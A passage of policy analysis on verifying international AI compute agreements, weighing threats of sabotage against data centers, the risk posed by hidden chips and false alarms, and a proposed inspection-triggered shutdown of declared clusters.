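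This solves the problem of location, but carrying out the threat could leave an evader with most of the remaining computing power. Suppose it has hidden 1 percent of the world's AI chips, and the two sides have declared nearly all the rest. If they then destroyed everything they had declared, the hidden chips would be most of what was left. The threat would still deter a state that valued its declared data centers more than this advantage. But it is weakest when a state has hidden many chips, which is the violation the other side most needs to deter.

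A false alarm could also cause the conflict that the threat was meant to prevent. If each of 1,000 sites had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of producing false evidence strong enough to justify an attack, the chance of at least one such case in a year would be 63 percent. Leaders might well hesitate and ask for more evidence, but a state that expected this would fear the threat less. Automatic retaliation would be more believable, but nobody would be able to notice a mistake before it happened.

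To reduce the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states explain in advance which actions would lead to which responses, build data centers far from cities, and make their data centers more transparent to one another. The last proposal suggests that the threat of sabotage cannot replace verification, because a state that knows little about its rival's data centers is more likely to attack by mistake.

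For declared sites, the parties could agree on a less dangerous response. If a cluster failed two independent tests, the operator would have to switch it off until inspectors had finished. The operator could restart the chips and would receive compensation if the alarm was false. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, two idle weeks on 29,000 chips would cost about $20 million, much less than a trade war or an attack. The shutdown would also pause any real training run while the inspectors worked. If the operator refused to shut down, other governments would have stronger grounds for acting against it. At a hidden site, the verifier would first have to find the building.
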